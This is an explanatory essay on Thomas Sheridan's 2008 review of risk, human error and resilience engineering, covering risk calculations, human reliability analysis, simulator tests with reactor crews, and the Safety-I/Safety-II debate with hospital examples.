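# Thomas B. Sheridan on risk, human error and system resilience

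## The 2008 article and the ideas behind it

Thomas B. Sheridan (born 1929) is an American engineer and emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he taught engineering and applied psychology and directed the Human-Machine Systems Laboratory. He has researched human performance and safety in fields including nuclear power, medicine and the control of robots in the air, in space and under the sea, according to *Thomas B. Sheridan*, a biography from the Volpe Center, the US transport department's research centre.

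In June 2008 the journal *Human Factors* published Sheridan's review *Risk, Human Error, and System Resilience* (volume 50, issue 3, pages 418–426). Human factors is the study of how well people and equipment fit together in technical systems. The issue marked the journal's fiftieth anniversary, and the bibliographic index researchr lists more than thirty contributions to the issue, many of which look back on one area of the field's research.

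The article compares two ways of making a hazardous system, such as a reactor or an airliner, safe. The older way is to analyse human error and calculate risk. The newer way, resilience engineering, is to build an organisation's ability to anticipate trouble, limit it and recover from it. Sheridan sets out the basic ideas of each approach, gives examples of their use by human factors engineers, and criticises both. He reports no new experiment. The account of the article below is based on its abstract, while the definitions and examples come from Sheridan's other writings and from other authors.

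Sheridan first discusses probabilistic risk analysis, in which analysts calculate how likely accidents are by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to them. He values its mathematical rigour, which lets analysts generalise from past errors to the points where a system is vulnerable. For instance, if maintenance crews have occasionally left a valve shut, analysts can use that record to estimate the probability of the error and work out which accidents it makes more likely.

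Sheridan criticizes prediction on two grounds. First, the definition of error is arbitrary, so analysts struggle to obtain valid probabilities of human error for their models. Second, future accidents will probably happen under conditions quite different from those of past ones. Better definitions and more careful counting could, at least in principle, make the error probabilities more trustworthy. They would help much less with predicting an accident unlike any before it, because there are no past cases to count.

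Sheridan describes resilience engineering as concerned with how an organisation works and with anticipating future events, mitigating them and preparing for "graceful recovery". In 2008 he judged that it lacked useful quantification and operational methods. If so, an airline that wanted to become more resilient would have had no good way to measure its resilience and little practical guidance on how to increase it. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, still describe resilience as poorly defined and difficult to measure.

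Sheridan advises using both approaches because they complement each other. Showing that each has faults is not enough to support that claim, since both may have the same gap. Resilience engineering does offer a plausible answer to unforeseen accidents, because a crew that can recover from many kinds of trouble does not need to have foreseen the particular kind it faces. It is less clear how resilience engineering helps with the arbitrary definition of error, unless it makes safety depend less on error probabilities.

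### How error became a research subject

A human error is an action, or a failure to act, that falls short of a standard set by the person, a rule or an observer. In *Human Error*, a commentary from 2003, Sheridan traces the modern study of error to the 1970s and 1980s, when applied psychologists and reliability engineers began to analyse accidents and near misses in large systems that public safety depended on. He names four disasters that spurred this work. In 1977, two Boeing 747s collided at Tenerife in the Canary Islands, the deadliest crash in aviation. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In 1984, a chemical plant at Bhopal in India released poison gas, and in 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded.

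Operator error did not explain all of these events. Sheridan and Nadler (2006) wrote in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* that design, procedures, management, training and regulation had all failed at Three Mile Island. *The Moment of Patient Safety*, a history of safety in Britain's National Health Service, finds that investigations of such disasters turned researchers' attention towards organisations and their managers, and that the idea of a "safety culture" took shape around the same time. So the accidents that made human error a popular topic also helped lead to an approach centred on the organisation, well before resilience engineering was named.

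Sheridan credits Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, with the leading role in this history. Risø had to evaluate whether the country should build nuclear power plants. Denmark eventually decided not to, although neighbouring Sweden and Germany built them.

The disasters explain the subject's popularity better than its origins, because Rasmussen's group had started years earlier. The group set out to design control and safety systems for hazardous plants, and began studying the people who ran them when it compared its results with accident records. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* describes this work. The group introduced a prototype digital console in a research reactor and learned from its operation. It studied professionals during their ordinary work, tracing faults in electronic equipment or running a conventional power plant. It also analysed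 more than 645 reports of human error from the nuclear and aviation industries. Little of this fitted an existing discipline. Rasmussen remarked in 1976 that anyone who studies human performance in real tasks soon finds himself "rushing in where angels fear to tread" (quoted in Kant, 2016, *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*).

John Senders, an engineer at the University of Toronto, held the first conference devoted to human error at his home in Maine in 1980. Cafazzo, Sellen and Norman (2021), in *Defending Against Medical Error*, recall that a second meeting took place three years later at Bellagio in Italy. James Reason in Manchester and Erik Hollnagel at Linköping in Sweden then wrote well-known books on error. Medicine took up the subject late, which Sheridan attributes to the fear of lawsuits, because a hospital that examined its mistakes in public gave its opponents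 material to use in court. Anaesthetists were among the first doctors to study error.

Rasmussen came to doubt that error was a proper object of study. In *The role of error in organizing behaviour* (2003), which a medical safety journal ran as a "classic paper", he examines three uses of the concept: estimating human reliability, tracing the causes of an accident afterwards, and designing reliable conditions of work. He concludes that researchers cannot treat errors as a separate category of behaviour, and should study how people control what they do in complex surroundings. If that is right, errors are harder to count reliably than equipment failures, because a pump can be checked against a specification, while an operator's action may be classed as an error only after its outcome is known. Sheridan's complaint in 2008 about arbitrary definitions therefore had a precedent in the work of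 Rasmussen, whom he had placed at the centre of the field.

### Risk as scenario, probability and consequence

In everyday speech a risk is the chance of something bad. Engineers need more than that, and commonly use a definition that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave in 1981. To describe a system's risk, an analyst answers three questions: what sequences of events could end in an accident, how likely is each sequence, and what harm would each do? The sequences are the scenarios. Paglioni and colleagues write the risk of one scenario as its probability multiplied by its consequence, and add up the results to get the risk of the whole system:

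Risk of a system = Σ Pr(sᵢ) × C(sᵢ)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the scenarios, Pr(sᵢ) is the probability of scenario sᵢ, C(sᵢ) is its consequence, and Σ is the sum over all the scenarios considered.

Suppose that a storage tank overflows once in ten years on average, setting off an alarm. If the operator responds, the spill costs $20,000 to clean up. If the operator misses the alarm, which happens one time in a thousand, the tank catches fire and the loss is $20 million. The spill has a yearly probability of about 1 in 10 and contributes about $2,000 a year to the risk. The fire has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and also contributes $2,000. The total risk of the system is about $4,000 a year.

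If the operator instead misses one alarm in a hundred, the fire becomes ten times as likely, its contribution rises to $20,000, and the total comes to about $22,000 a year. With the same tank and alarm, a mistaken figure for one human action has changed the answer more than fivefold, which is why Sheridan's doubt about the validity of such figures matters so much to the method.

The sum gives the spill and the fire equal weight, though a company could absorb a spill every ten years and might not survive the fire. A decision-maker therefore usually needs to see the separate scenarios as well as the total. The sum also covers only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. If the overflow could also poison a river and nobody listed that, the calculated risk leaves out that harm. Such omissions matter because, as Sheridan points out, future accidents are likely to differ from past ones.

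Informal judgement is still not a better guide, because people handle very small probabilities badly. Sheridan and Nadler note that people tend to regard one in 100,000 and one in 100 million as much the same, although the first is a thousand times the second. A written calculation at least keeps the two distinct, but it does not prevent errors when the inputs are guesses about very rare events.

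Paglioni and colleagues also object that risk, so defined, leaves out how a system responds once something has failed. That seems a little too strong, because an analyst can write recovery into a scenario, such as the operator's response to the alarm in the tank example. But the analyst cannot include a recovery that people improvise in a situation nobody described beforehand, which is the kind resilience engineers mainly want to make possible.

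### Supervisory control

The operator in the tank example responds to an alarm while equipment does the routine work. Sheridan spent much of his career on such arrangements, and in his *Fellow Profile* for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society he lists models of supervisory control among his significant contributions. In supervisory control, a person plans, instructs and monitors a computer that does the direct controlling, and steps in when needed. The name comes from an analogy with an office, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. The person is like a manager who gives general directions, and the computer takes the place of the staff who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

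The supervisor has five tasks:

1. Plan: decide what the computer should control, and when it should stop.
2. Teach the computer: program the plan into it.
3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: break into the automatic operation to start a different task, deal with an emergency or make a repair.
5. Learn: draw on experience to plan better next time.

Their everyday example is an elevator operator. The doors close automatically, but when the operator sees that a passenger is about to step in, he or she presses the "door open" button to stop and reverse them. The operator monitors by watching the doors and intervenes by pressing the button. The planning and teaching are hard to see because the people who wired the elevator did most of both in advance. The operator learns by noticing that passengers with luggage need longer and pressing the button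 sooner the next day.

A supervisor monitors and adjusts with little or no delay, returns from intervening to instructing the computer at longer intervals, and applies lessons to new plans at still longer intervals. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short statement on the subject, lists six tasks because it separates diagnosing a problem from intervening to fix it. This distinction is useful for studying accidents because a supervisor can diagnose a fault correctly and then intervene wrongly, or carry out an intervention without error but base it on a wrong diagnosis.

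Supervisory control is relevant to both sides of the 2008 comparison because automation does not remove people, or their errors, from a system. Sheridan and Nadler say the root problem is the belief that automation simply replaces people and must therefore reduce failures. Someone still plans the work, programs the machine and takes over when it fails. A programming error may also cause harm hours or months later, when the person who made it is no longer there to notice.

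The supervisor whose missed alarm raises the calculated risk is also the person a nuclear plant relies on when events differ from those in the calculation. In the plants that Sheridan and Hennessy described in 1984, automatic equipment inserted the boron rods and injected the coolant when conditions became extreme. The operators had to take the follow-up actions, and they managed less threatening failures entirely by themselves. For most complex processes, specialists then thought people were far better than any computer-based control system at finding the best course in unusual circumstances, partly because nobody could write down the equations for such circumstances. Sheridan and Hennessy's account came out of a 1983 workshop. Rasmussen attended it, as did David Woods, who then worked for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse and later helped to develop resilience engineering.

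## The case for analysing error and calculating risk

Probabilistic risk analysis requires engineers to write down what they believe about a system's safety, as a list of scenarios with a probability for each. Colleagues can dispute such a list more easily than an experienced manager's feeling that a plant is safe, even though the manager may be right. A reviewer who doubts one of the figures, such as the rate of missed alarms in the tank example, can replace it and recalculate.

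The calculation also shows which failures matter most. Operators may perform hundreds of tasks, and managers cannot improve all of them at once. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of probabilistic risk analysis that estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. French, Bedford and colleagues (2011), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, a critical review for managers, suggest that HRA is most useful when designers and managers use it to find possible errors and roughly rank them. They are much more wary of regulators relying on the final probability to license a plant, and advise treating such totals sceptically.

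Leaving people out of the calculation would be worse. French and colleagues cite statistics that implicate human error in over 90% of failures in the nuclear industry, over 80% in the chemical industry and over 70% of aviation accidents. These figures depend on what investigators chose to call error, so they are rough at best. Still, an analysis that covered only equipment would miss a large share of the ways plants fail.

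Estimating a probability is also useful because the estimate can be shown to be wrong. If an analyst predicts that one crew in fifty will fail at a task and half the crews fail, the prediction was clearly bad. Researchers have twice run large tests of this sort with reactor crews in simulators.

### Kinds of error

Alan Swain, who developed an early method of human reliability analysis, distinguished errors of omission, in which someone fails to take a required action, from errors of commission, in which someone takes a wrong or unnecessary one. A mechanic who forgets to reopen a valve after maintenance commits an error of omission, and one who closes the wrong valve commits an error of commission. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) credit Swain with this distinction in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*.

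Analysts have generally found errors of omission easier to model than errors of commission. They can go down a written procedure and ask what happens if the operator skips each step, but no list covers all the wrong things an operator might do. French and colleagues consider the division too stark, because stress, training and the influence of a group affect behaviour in ways that neither label describes.

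James Reason divided errors by where the person's thinking or action went wrong. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries it out incorrectly. In a lapse, the plan is right but the person forgets part of it. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong.

*State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) recounts a wartime case that fits the description of a slip. In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis examined the controls of the B-17 bomber, which had crashed on landing unusually often. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and adjacent, and pilots busy with landing retracted the gear when they meant to move the flaps.

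*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulator experiment that provides examples of the other two. One reactor crew missed an instruction to stop the main coolant pumps, which looks like a lapse. Their technical adviser noticed within a minute. Another crew misjudged the state of the cooling system, concluded that an instruction to stop the last emergency injection pump did not apply, and left the pump running. The pressure stayed high and a relief valve opened. Leaving the pump on was a mistake, because the crew did what they intended but had the wrong diagnosis.

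Leaving the pump running was also an error of omission, so the event fits both schemes. Swain's label describes what happened to the plant, while Reason's helps identify the cause. A checklist might help a crew that forgets a step, but would do little for one that reads the step and believes it does not apply.

Experts do not all classify errors in the same way. Analysts usually group lapses with slips, as failures to carry out a good plan, but Xiao and colleagues group them with mistakes, as failures of planning.

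### From error probability to accident frequency

A human error probability is the number of errors on a task divided by the number of opportunities for error, or an expert's estimate of that ratio. It enters a risk calculation in five steps:

1. The analyst chooses an event that starts the trouble, such as a burst pipe, and estimates how often it happens in a year.
2. The analyst lists what people and equipment must then do to prevent harm, and draws an event tree, a diagram that branches into success and failure at each task.
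3. For each human task, the analyst defines failure, often by setting a time limit.
4. The analyst estimates the human error probability, from records if there are enough of them, and otherwise by adjusting a standard figure to suit the conditions.
5. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in an accident, and adds up the paths.

Multiplying each path's frequency by its consequence then gives the risk, as in the tank example. Gautam, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Logical Interdependencies*, show how the fourth step works when there are few records. They use SPAR-H, a method developed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It starts from an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis task and 0.001 for an action task. The analyst then rates eight conditions, including the time available, stress and training, and each rating multiplies the starting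 figure.

One of their tasks is deciding how much water to release from a dam in California. They judged that the complexity of the decision doubled the chance of error, that good working practices multiplied it by 0.8, and that the other six conditions made no difference. This raised the probability from 0.01 to about 0.016. Someone who thinks the operators are also short of time can see which multiplier to change.

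The fifth step is risky if one failure makes another more likely. French and colleagues imagine seven safety barriers that each fail one time in ten. If the barriers are independent, all seven fail together once in ten million. In practice few barriers are independent, and people are often the link between them. At Chernobyl, operators under pressure to finish an experiment within a fixed time compromised several barriers at once.

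In an invented example with only one human task, an operator must rescue an automated system twice a year. If the operator fails, a backup takes over, and the backup fails 1 time in 100, independently of the operator. To estimate the human error probability, researchers watch 1,000 rescues in a simulator. They find 20 errors under a strict definition, which counts every departure from the procedure, and 2 under a lenient definition, which counts only failed rescues.

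Strict definition: 2 × 20/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.0004 accidents a year

Lenient definition: 2 × 2/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.00004 accidents a year

The predicted average time between accidents is 2,500 years under the strict definition and 25,000 years under the lenient one. If the regulator allowed one accident in 10,000 years, the system would fail under the strict definition and pass under the lenient one, even though the operators' behaviour was the same.

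### Is the definition of error arbitrary?

This gives force to Sheridan's first objection, that the definition of error is arbitrary. In the invented example, the objection has a fairly good reply. The calculation depends on how often the backup has to take over, and the backup does not take over when an operator departs from the procedure but still completes the rescue. The lenient count is therefore the right one for this purpose. A training manager might reasonably prefer the strict count, but should not use it in this calculation.

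Real tasks are seldom so clear. In one of the accidents that Forester and colleagues simulated, a tube burst in a steam generator, a vessel in which hot water from the reactor boils other water to drive the turbine. The crew had to isolate the damaged generator and keep its pressure low enough that a relief valve did not open. The experimenters estimated that the crew had about 40 minutes to do this, and used that limit as the test of success. Three of the four crews missed it, but two of those three still kept the valve closed. The error rate was therefore three in four if judged by the time limit, but one in four if judged by whether the valve opened.

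In some cases the experimenters set stricter criteria than a normal risk analysis would, because they wanted to observe success and failure clearly. Analysts often face this trade-off when they choose which errors to count. If they count only the errors that would really matter, they have very few, and the estimated rate is imprecise. For example, two errors in 1,000 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 140 (a 95% confidence interval). Counting more kinds of error gives a steadier estimate, but that estimate may describe the wrong thing.

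In 2007, the year before Sheridan's article, the same journal published a broader attack, *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners*, by Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher then at Lund University in Sweden. Dekker starts from an estimate that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. With 700,000 doctors in the country, the higher figure is about one death a year for every seven doctors. About 80 million gun owners cause about 1,500 accidental deaths a year, or one for every 53,000 owners. By the higher estimate, a doctor is about 7,500 times as likely as a gun owner to kill someone by mistake.

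Dekker calls the comparison ridiculous and uses it to mock organisations that judge safety by counting errors. It is less damaging to human reliability analysis than it looks, because Dekker's rates divide deaths by the number of people, while a human error probability divides errors by opportunities. Doctors treat sick patients all year and many guns go unused, so doctors have far more opportunities to make a fatal error.

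Dekker has better evidence in an experiment that Erik Hollnagel and René Amalberti reported in 2001. Psychologists and air traffic controllers watched other controllers at work and recorded errors, using the same classification. Both groups had the same training in the method, but they recorded different numbers and kinds of error, and very few errors appeared on both lists. The psychologists tended to blame lapses of attention or memory, while the controllers blamed equipment, staffing and lack of time. The controllers being watched said that both groups were wrong, and that many of the supposed errors were deliberate ways of managing problems they had foreseen.

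Dekker concludes that there is nothing inherently true about an error, and that observers create it by agreeing on a language for it. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Observers who disagree about a controller's attention could still agree on whether two aircraft came too close together. The experiment is good evidence against relying on rates that depend on observers' labels, but much weaker evidence against relying on rates of events that instruments record.

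Rasmussen's view in *The role of error in organizing behaviour*, that errors are not a separate category of behaviour, is harder to answer this way. Two of the crews with the burst tube, for example, isolated the damaged generator from their own knowledge while still working through a different procedure, which a general guide to the emergency procedures allowed. The crew whose valve opened later followed a procedure to the letter, but took the wrong branch because of a momentary pressure reading, and the valve went on releasing steam for about another ten minutes. An observer who treated every departure from the expected procedure as an error would have faulted the two crews that isolated the generator early, rather than the crew that took the wrong branch.

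An analyst can accept all this and still estimate how often crews fail, just as insurers estimate how often houses burn down without supposing that all fires have the same cause. Rasmussen's point does make it harder to apply an error probability from one situation to another, since the same habit may help in one and harm in the other. Experiments can test whether analysts can apply these probabilities well enough.

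### Tests against simulator crews

In 2014 the NRC published *The International HRA Empirical Study*, the first major comparison of such predictions with the performance of real crews in a full simulator. Fourteen licensed crews took part at a research centre in Halden, Norway. They faced a burst steam generator tube and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, each in a simple and a complex version. Thirteen teams of analysts estimated how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks. The crews did not know in advance what they would face, and the staff who assessed their performance had not seen the predictions.

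In the simple version of the burst tube scenario, all 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator. In the complex version, some of the radiation indicators had also failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate it. One team of analysts had put the probability of failure at 0.02. They had assumed that crews would need no further diagnosis once they had opened the emergency procedures, but the crews had to keep interpreting the situation as they worked through the procedures.

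Different teams also gave very different answers for the same task. In the burst-tube accidents, their estimates differed by up to a factor of about 100, even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest. No method consistently gave cautious estimates, so a regulator could not choose one to err on the safe side.

Most teams also misjudged how well crews would recover. When the water supply failed in the complex version, seven of the ten crews whose results the researchers could analyse did not start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry. Most analysts expected a crew that had failed once to be more likely to fail again, and one team put the probability of a second failure at about 0.3. But all seven crews started the cooling in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. They had received new information as the situation changed, and acted on it.

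The analysts did better at judging which tasks were harder. Taken together, their estimates put the four hardest burst-tube tasks in the right order. Teams that described specific ways a crew might go wrong often foresaw what the crews did, although this did not always make their probability estimates better. The NRC concluded that human reliability analysis can predict how crews perform, but needs important improvements.

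For easy tasks, the experiment was too small to distinguish good predictions from bad ones. If none of 14 crews fails, the true probability of failure could plausibly be anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.13, so almost any estimate would fit that result. This limitation is serious because licensing decisions often depend on small probabilities.

Forester and colleagues repeated the test at an American plant with four crews and nine teams of analysts. This time at least two teams used each method, and the analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. The estimates were closer together than before. For most tasks the highest was between 10 and 30 times the lowest, although for the easiest task the gap was about a thousandfold. The estimates mostly followed the real order of difficulty. Some analysts had taken part in the earlier study and may have learned from it.

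Teams that used the same method usually produced estimates within a factor of ten of each other, but sometimes for different reasons. One team might expect a crew to misunderstand the situation, while another might expect the crew to understand it but press the wrong button. Preventing these two errors would require different measures. Both experiments therefore support using the method to rank tasks, as French and colleagues recommend, more than trusting any single probability.

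### Accidents unlike earlier ones

Sheridan's second objection is that future accidents will probably differ from past ones. Defenders of risk analysis can reply that they break an accident into parts, such as a failed indicator or a late response, estimate each part from experience, and combine the parts in new ways. This lets analysts study accidents that have never happened.

But people may handle each part well and still fail when the parts come together. In the hardest accident that Forester and colleagues simulated, an electrical panel failed and set off many alarms. Soon afterwards the main coolant pumps lost both water supplies that protected their seals. The crews had about seven to nine minutes to stop these pumps and start a spare pump to supply the seals. Three of the four crews stopped the pumps before the seals overheated, but none started the spare pump. They had practised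 losing these supplies only as part of a general power failure, about once every two years, and had never met this combination. Most of the methods underestimated how hard the task was.

The experimenters gave the analysts an advantage by telling them what the accident would be. At a real plant, somebody has to think of the accident first. Neither experiment tested whether analysts can do that, so the good results on ranking do little to answer Sheridan's objection.

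A leak at the Sellafield nuclear site in England shows how much an analysis based on a list of tasks might miss. Staff discovered the leak in 2005, although there had been signs of trouble for months. French and colleagues explain that people had misread or dismissed the signs because they believed the fairly modern plant was free of error. In their view, methods of human reliability analysis concentrate on simple tasks that operators perform in a fixed order. An event tree can easily include an operator who misses an alarm, but it has no obvious place for an organisation that spends months explaining away the evidence.

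### Current practice

Analysts still use error probabilities despite these difficulties. Xiao and colleagues found in 2025 that the field still had too little good data and relied on expert judgement. They hope that artificial intelligence will help to detect errors and improve the estimates, but say that this too will require richer data.

In their dam study, published in October 2026, Gautam and colleagues applied the approach to organisations that have to work together. They took 18 rules from the dam's control manual and related documents, used SPAR-H to estimate how likely people were to break each one, and traced how the failures could spread. Their model gave a 7% probability that the dam would fail and a 3% probability of harm to communities downstream. It also showed which rules seem routine in normal operation but contribute heavily when something goes wrong, the kind of ranking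 risk analysis does best.

The probabilities deserve more caution. The researchers rated the working conditions by consensus among themselves, although they tested how far uncertainty in the ratings affected the results. In the American simulator experiment, SPAR-H had given somewhat less consistent results than the other methods, but only two teams had used it.

How Gautam and colleagues define failure matters even more. Some rules require both a diagnosis and an action, and they count such a task as failed only if the person gets both wrong. With the standard starting figures, the probability of that is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. If getting either part wrong counts as failure, the probability is about 0.011, more than a thousand times as high. One of the rules requires the US Army Corps of Engineers to work out a schedule for releasing water and send it to the city that runs the power plant.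 The city can't use a schedule it never receives, so the higher figure seems closer to the truth for that rule. Gautam and colleagues state their definition openly, so anyone who disagrees with it can change it and recalculate.

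## The case for resilience engineering

In 2006 Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, the first book on the approach. The book grew out of a meeting of fourteen researchers in Sweden two years earlier. They started from the idea that people seldom work exactly as their procedures describe. Teams are short-staffed, information arrives late and goals conflict, so people adjust what they do. These adjustments usually keep the work going safely, but sometimes the same kind of adjustment contributes to an accident. If success and failure both come from everyday adjustments, an organisation cannot become safe just by eliminating errors, because it also needs the ability to adapt.

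The 2006 book defined resilience as an organisation's ability to keep or regain a stable state, so that it can go on operating after a serious accident or under continuous stress. Researchers later moved away from this definition because it covered only threats and stress, as the web page *Resilience Engineering* explains. They now prefer to speak of resilient performance, which is something an organisation does, instead of resilience as a property it has. Nemeth, Wears and colleagues add in *Minding the Gaps* that resilience is not tied to tallies of harmful events or estimates of their probability. Doubts about error counts therefore do little to weaken the idea, but its supporters need other evidence that an organisation is resilient.

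They have a strong case for studying ordinary work. Accident reports alone cannot show whether skipping a check makes accidents more likely. Suppose staff had skipped a check before eight out of ten accidents. If they skip it on 80% of all occasions, accidents are no more common when they skip it than when they do it. If they skip it on only 20% of occasions, the accident rate is 16 times as high when they skip it. To distinguish these cases, somebody has to observe the days when nothing went wrong. Such observations also help conventional risk analysts estimate error probabilities.

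Resilience engineers also want organisations to cope with accidents that nobody planned for. Engineers build a nuclear plant to withstand a specified set of events, called its design basis. In *Resilience Engineering*, a chapter in a book about the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Furuta (2015) argues that conventional methods have paid too little attention to risks outside the design basis. It is hard to test whether adaptable organisations handle such events better, because the events are rare and differ from one another.

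### Four abilities in a hospital pharmacy

Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities. An organisation anticipates by preparing for conditions that have not yet arisen, monitors by watching for signs of change, responds by changing what it does, and learns by using both good and bad experience to do better next time.

The pharmacy at Osaka University Hospital in Japan had some of these abilities, and they both prevented and caused trouble. In *Effect of improvement measures in reducing interruptions in a Japanese hospital pharmacy*, Kojima, Kinoshita and colleagues (2023) studied the unit that dispensed oral and topical medicines to 24 wards. Five or six pharmacists ran it during the day. The department anticipated the busiest hours and scheduled help from other units, and on one day up to 13 pharmacists worked on the prescriptions. It also limited deliveries to four a day to save labour.

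The nurses then had to adapt to the pharmacy's adjustment. They could not see whether a medicine was ready, and the next delivery might be hours away, so they phoned or came to the counter. Over five weekdays in February 2017, calls and visits interrupted the pharmacists every 2.6 minutes on average. Such interruptions contribute to dispensing errors. The pharmacy had asked nurses to phone less, but unsurprisingly nothing changed, since phoning was how they got urgent medicines to patients on time.

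Kojima and colleagues found this cycle by interviewing staff, logging every call and drawing a diagram of how each group's behaviour affected the other. A count of dispensing errors would not have revealed it. The hospital then installed boxes from which ward staff could collect medicines without a pharmacist's help, a computer display of each prescription's progress, and a system for requesting extra deliveries. In July 2020, four months after the last of these came into use, interruptions occurred every 6.7 minutes, about 60% less often than before.

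The comparison covers five weekdays before and five after, at one hospital, with no control group. Other changes over those three years, including the pandemic, could explain some of the fall, but the reasons for the calls suggest that the new measures caused much of it. Calls to check on a medicine's progress, which the display made unnecessary, fell from ten a day to one, while calls for miscellaneous reasons did not fall. Nobody measured dispensing errors, so it is unknown whether patients became safer.

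### Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel later contrasted two ways of thinking about safety. In Safety-I, an organisation is safe when as little as possible goes wrong, so its managers look for failures and try to prevent them, often by adding rules. In Safety-II, it is safe when it can succeed under varying conditions, so its managers study how work usually goes right and support the people doing it. They compare "work as imagined", the process that protocols describe, with "work as done".

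Results from Dutch hospitals suggest that rules may eventually stop bringing improvement. *Can using the functional resonance analysis method, as an intervention, improve patient safety* (Van Dijk, Meulman and colleagues, 2021) describes a national safety programme that ran from 2008 to 2012. The rate of preventable injuries from medical care fell from 2.3% to 1.6%. The rate of potentially preventable injuries, a different measure, then showed no further improvement between 2012 (4.0%) and 2016 (4.3%). This is a reason to try another approach, but it is not evidence that Safety-II would work better.

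Leveson co-edited the 2006 book but rejects Hollnagel's contrast. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) calls Safety-I a straw man that matches no industry Leveson has met in 40 years of safety engineering. Hollnagel writes, for example, that risk assessment as usually practised assumes designers have foreseen everything that can go wrong. Leveson replies that engineers commonly talk about "unknown unknowns". If they believed they had foreseen and dealt with everything, they would put the risk at zero and have no need to assess it.

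Leveson also considers Safety-II a step backwards, because it relies almost entirely on the behaviour of operators. In her view, engineers have to build flexibility into the system as a whole. Her alternative, Safety-III, extends methods that the American aerospace and defence industries have used since the 1950s. It treats safety as a control problem, so an analyst asks whether managers, operators and equipment can keep a process within safe limits and get the feedback they need to do so.

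The straw-man charge is convincing for reactors and aircraft, but less so for hospitals, many of which do rely on protocols and incident reports. Leveson accepts that a few organisations with unsophisticated methods may fit Hollnagel's description. The Osaka hospital changed its pharmacists' and nurses' equipment and information so that they had less to adapt to, rather than asking them to be more adaptable, which is close to what Leveson recommends.

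Hollnagel doesn't propose to abandon prevention. Leveson complains that his 2014 book attacks successful practices for 200 pages and then advises organisations to continue them alongside Safety-II. The practical dispute is therefore mostly about emphasis and money. Leveson fears that Safety-II will draw resources away from methods that work.

In *A Systems‐Based Approach for Analyzing Interorganizational Coordination Within Port Risk Control Structures*, Meléndez and Goerlandt (2026) try to combine Leveson's model of who controls what, which resilience engineers tend to neglect, with resilience engineering's concern with adapting, which Leveson's model does not emphasise. So far they have applied this combined approach only to the information guide of the port of Halifax in Canada, so nobody knows whether it would make a port safer.

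### Methods and their results

In 2008 Sheridan judged that resilience engineering had yet to provide useful operational methods. Progress was slow at first. Anderson, Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model*, still called the philosophy clear but its application slow. Today the approach does have methods that people can learn and use. A prominent one is Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which analysts carry out in stages:

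1. Choose a process to study, such as discharging a patient from hospital.
2. List its activities, called functions. For each one, record what starts it, what it produces, what must already be in place, what it needs or uses up, how time affects it, and what controls it. Then link the functions into a map.
3. Consider how each function might vary, for example by finishing late.
4. Work out how several variations could combine.
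5. Decide how to manage the combinations that could cause harm.

The fourth stage gives the method its name. A doctor may be late in deciding that a patient can go home, and the pharmacy may be busy that afternoon. Either delay alone might be harmless, but together they could leave a nurse no time to check the patient's medicines.

Many users never get that far. Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues (2026), in *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare*, reviewed 68 studies. All of them described the process and its functions, and 45 described how the functions might vary. Only 30 described how variations could combine, and 20 (29%) covered every stage. The reviewers leniently counted a stage as covered if a study reported any one aspect of it. They also found that researchers interpreted key terms such as "variability" differently. Some studies may have done more than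 they reported, but much of the published work seems to use FRAM mainly to map how people work.

Such maps can still be useful. In *Enhancing team process improvement through the implementation of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner (2026) used FRAM to study how staff on nine wards in eight Dutch hospitals check patients' medicines at discharge. They interviewed 63 nurses, doctors and pharmacy technicians and compared their accounts with the protocols. The real process involved more activities and people than the protocols described. On one ward, some nurses kept phoning the pharmacy about deliveries because they did not know the answer was in the patient's file. Eight of the nine wards proposed or made improvements, but only one wrote them up in the action plan the researchers had requested.

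Van Dijk and colleagues had originally planned a more ambitious study, a stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward receives the treatment but in random order. Comparing wards that have had the treatment with those still waiting lets researchers separate its effect from changes that affect all hospitals at once. The pandemic made this impossible. Wards joined when they had time, and the researchers did not determine the effect on safety.

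Even the full trial might not have tested Safety-II fairly. Its main measure of safety was how often staff followed the protocols, such as the percentage of discharged patients whose medicines they had checked. Supporters of Safety-II believe that departing from a protocol is sometimes safer, so a ward could have improved by their standards but scored worse in the trial. Counting injuries or medication errors would have been fairer, but it would have required many more patients because such events are less common.

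Other methods have the same shortage of evidence about patients. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 articles on 16 tools for learning from success, excluding FRAM. In one popular scheme, Learning from Excellence, staff report colleagues' good work and discuss what others can learn from it. In one survey, 93% of respondents agreed that such reports could improve morale, but this does not show that the scheme helps patients.

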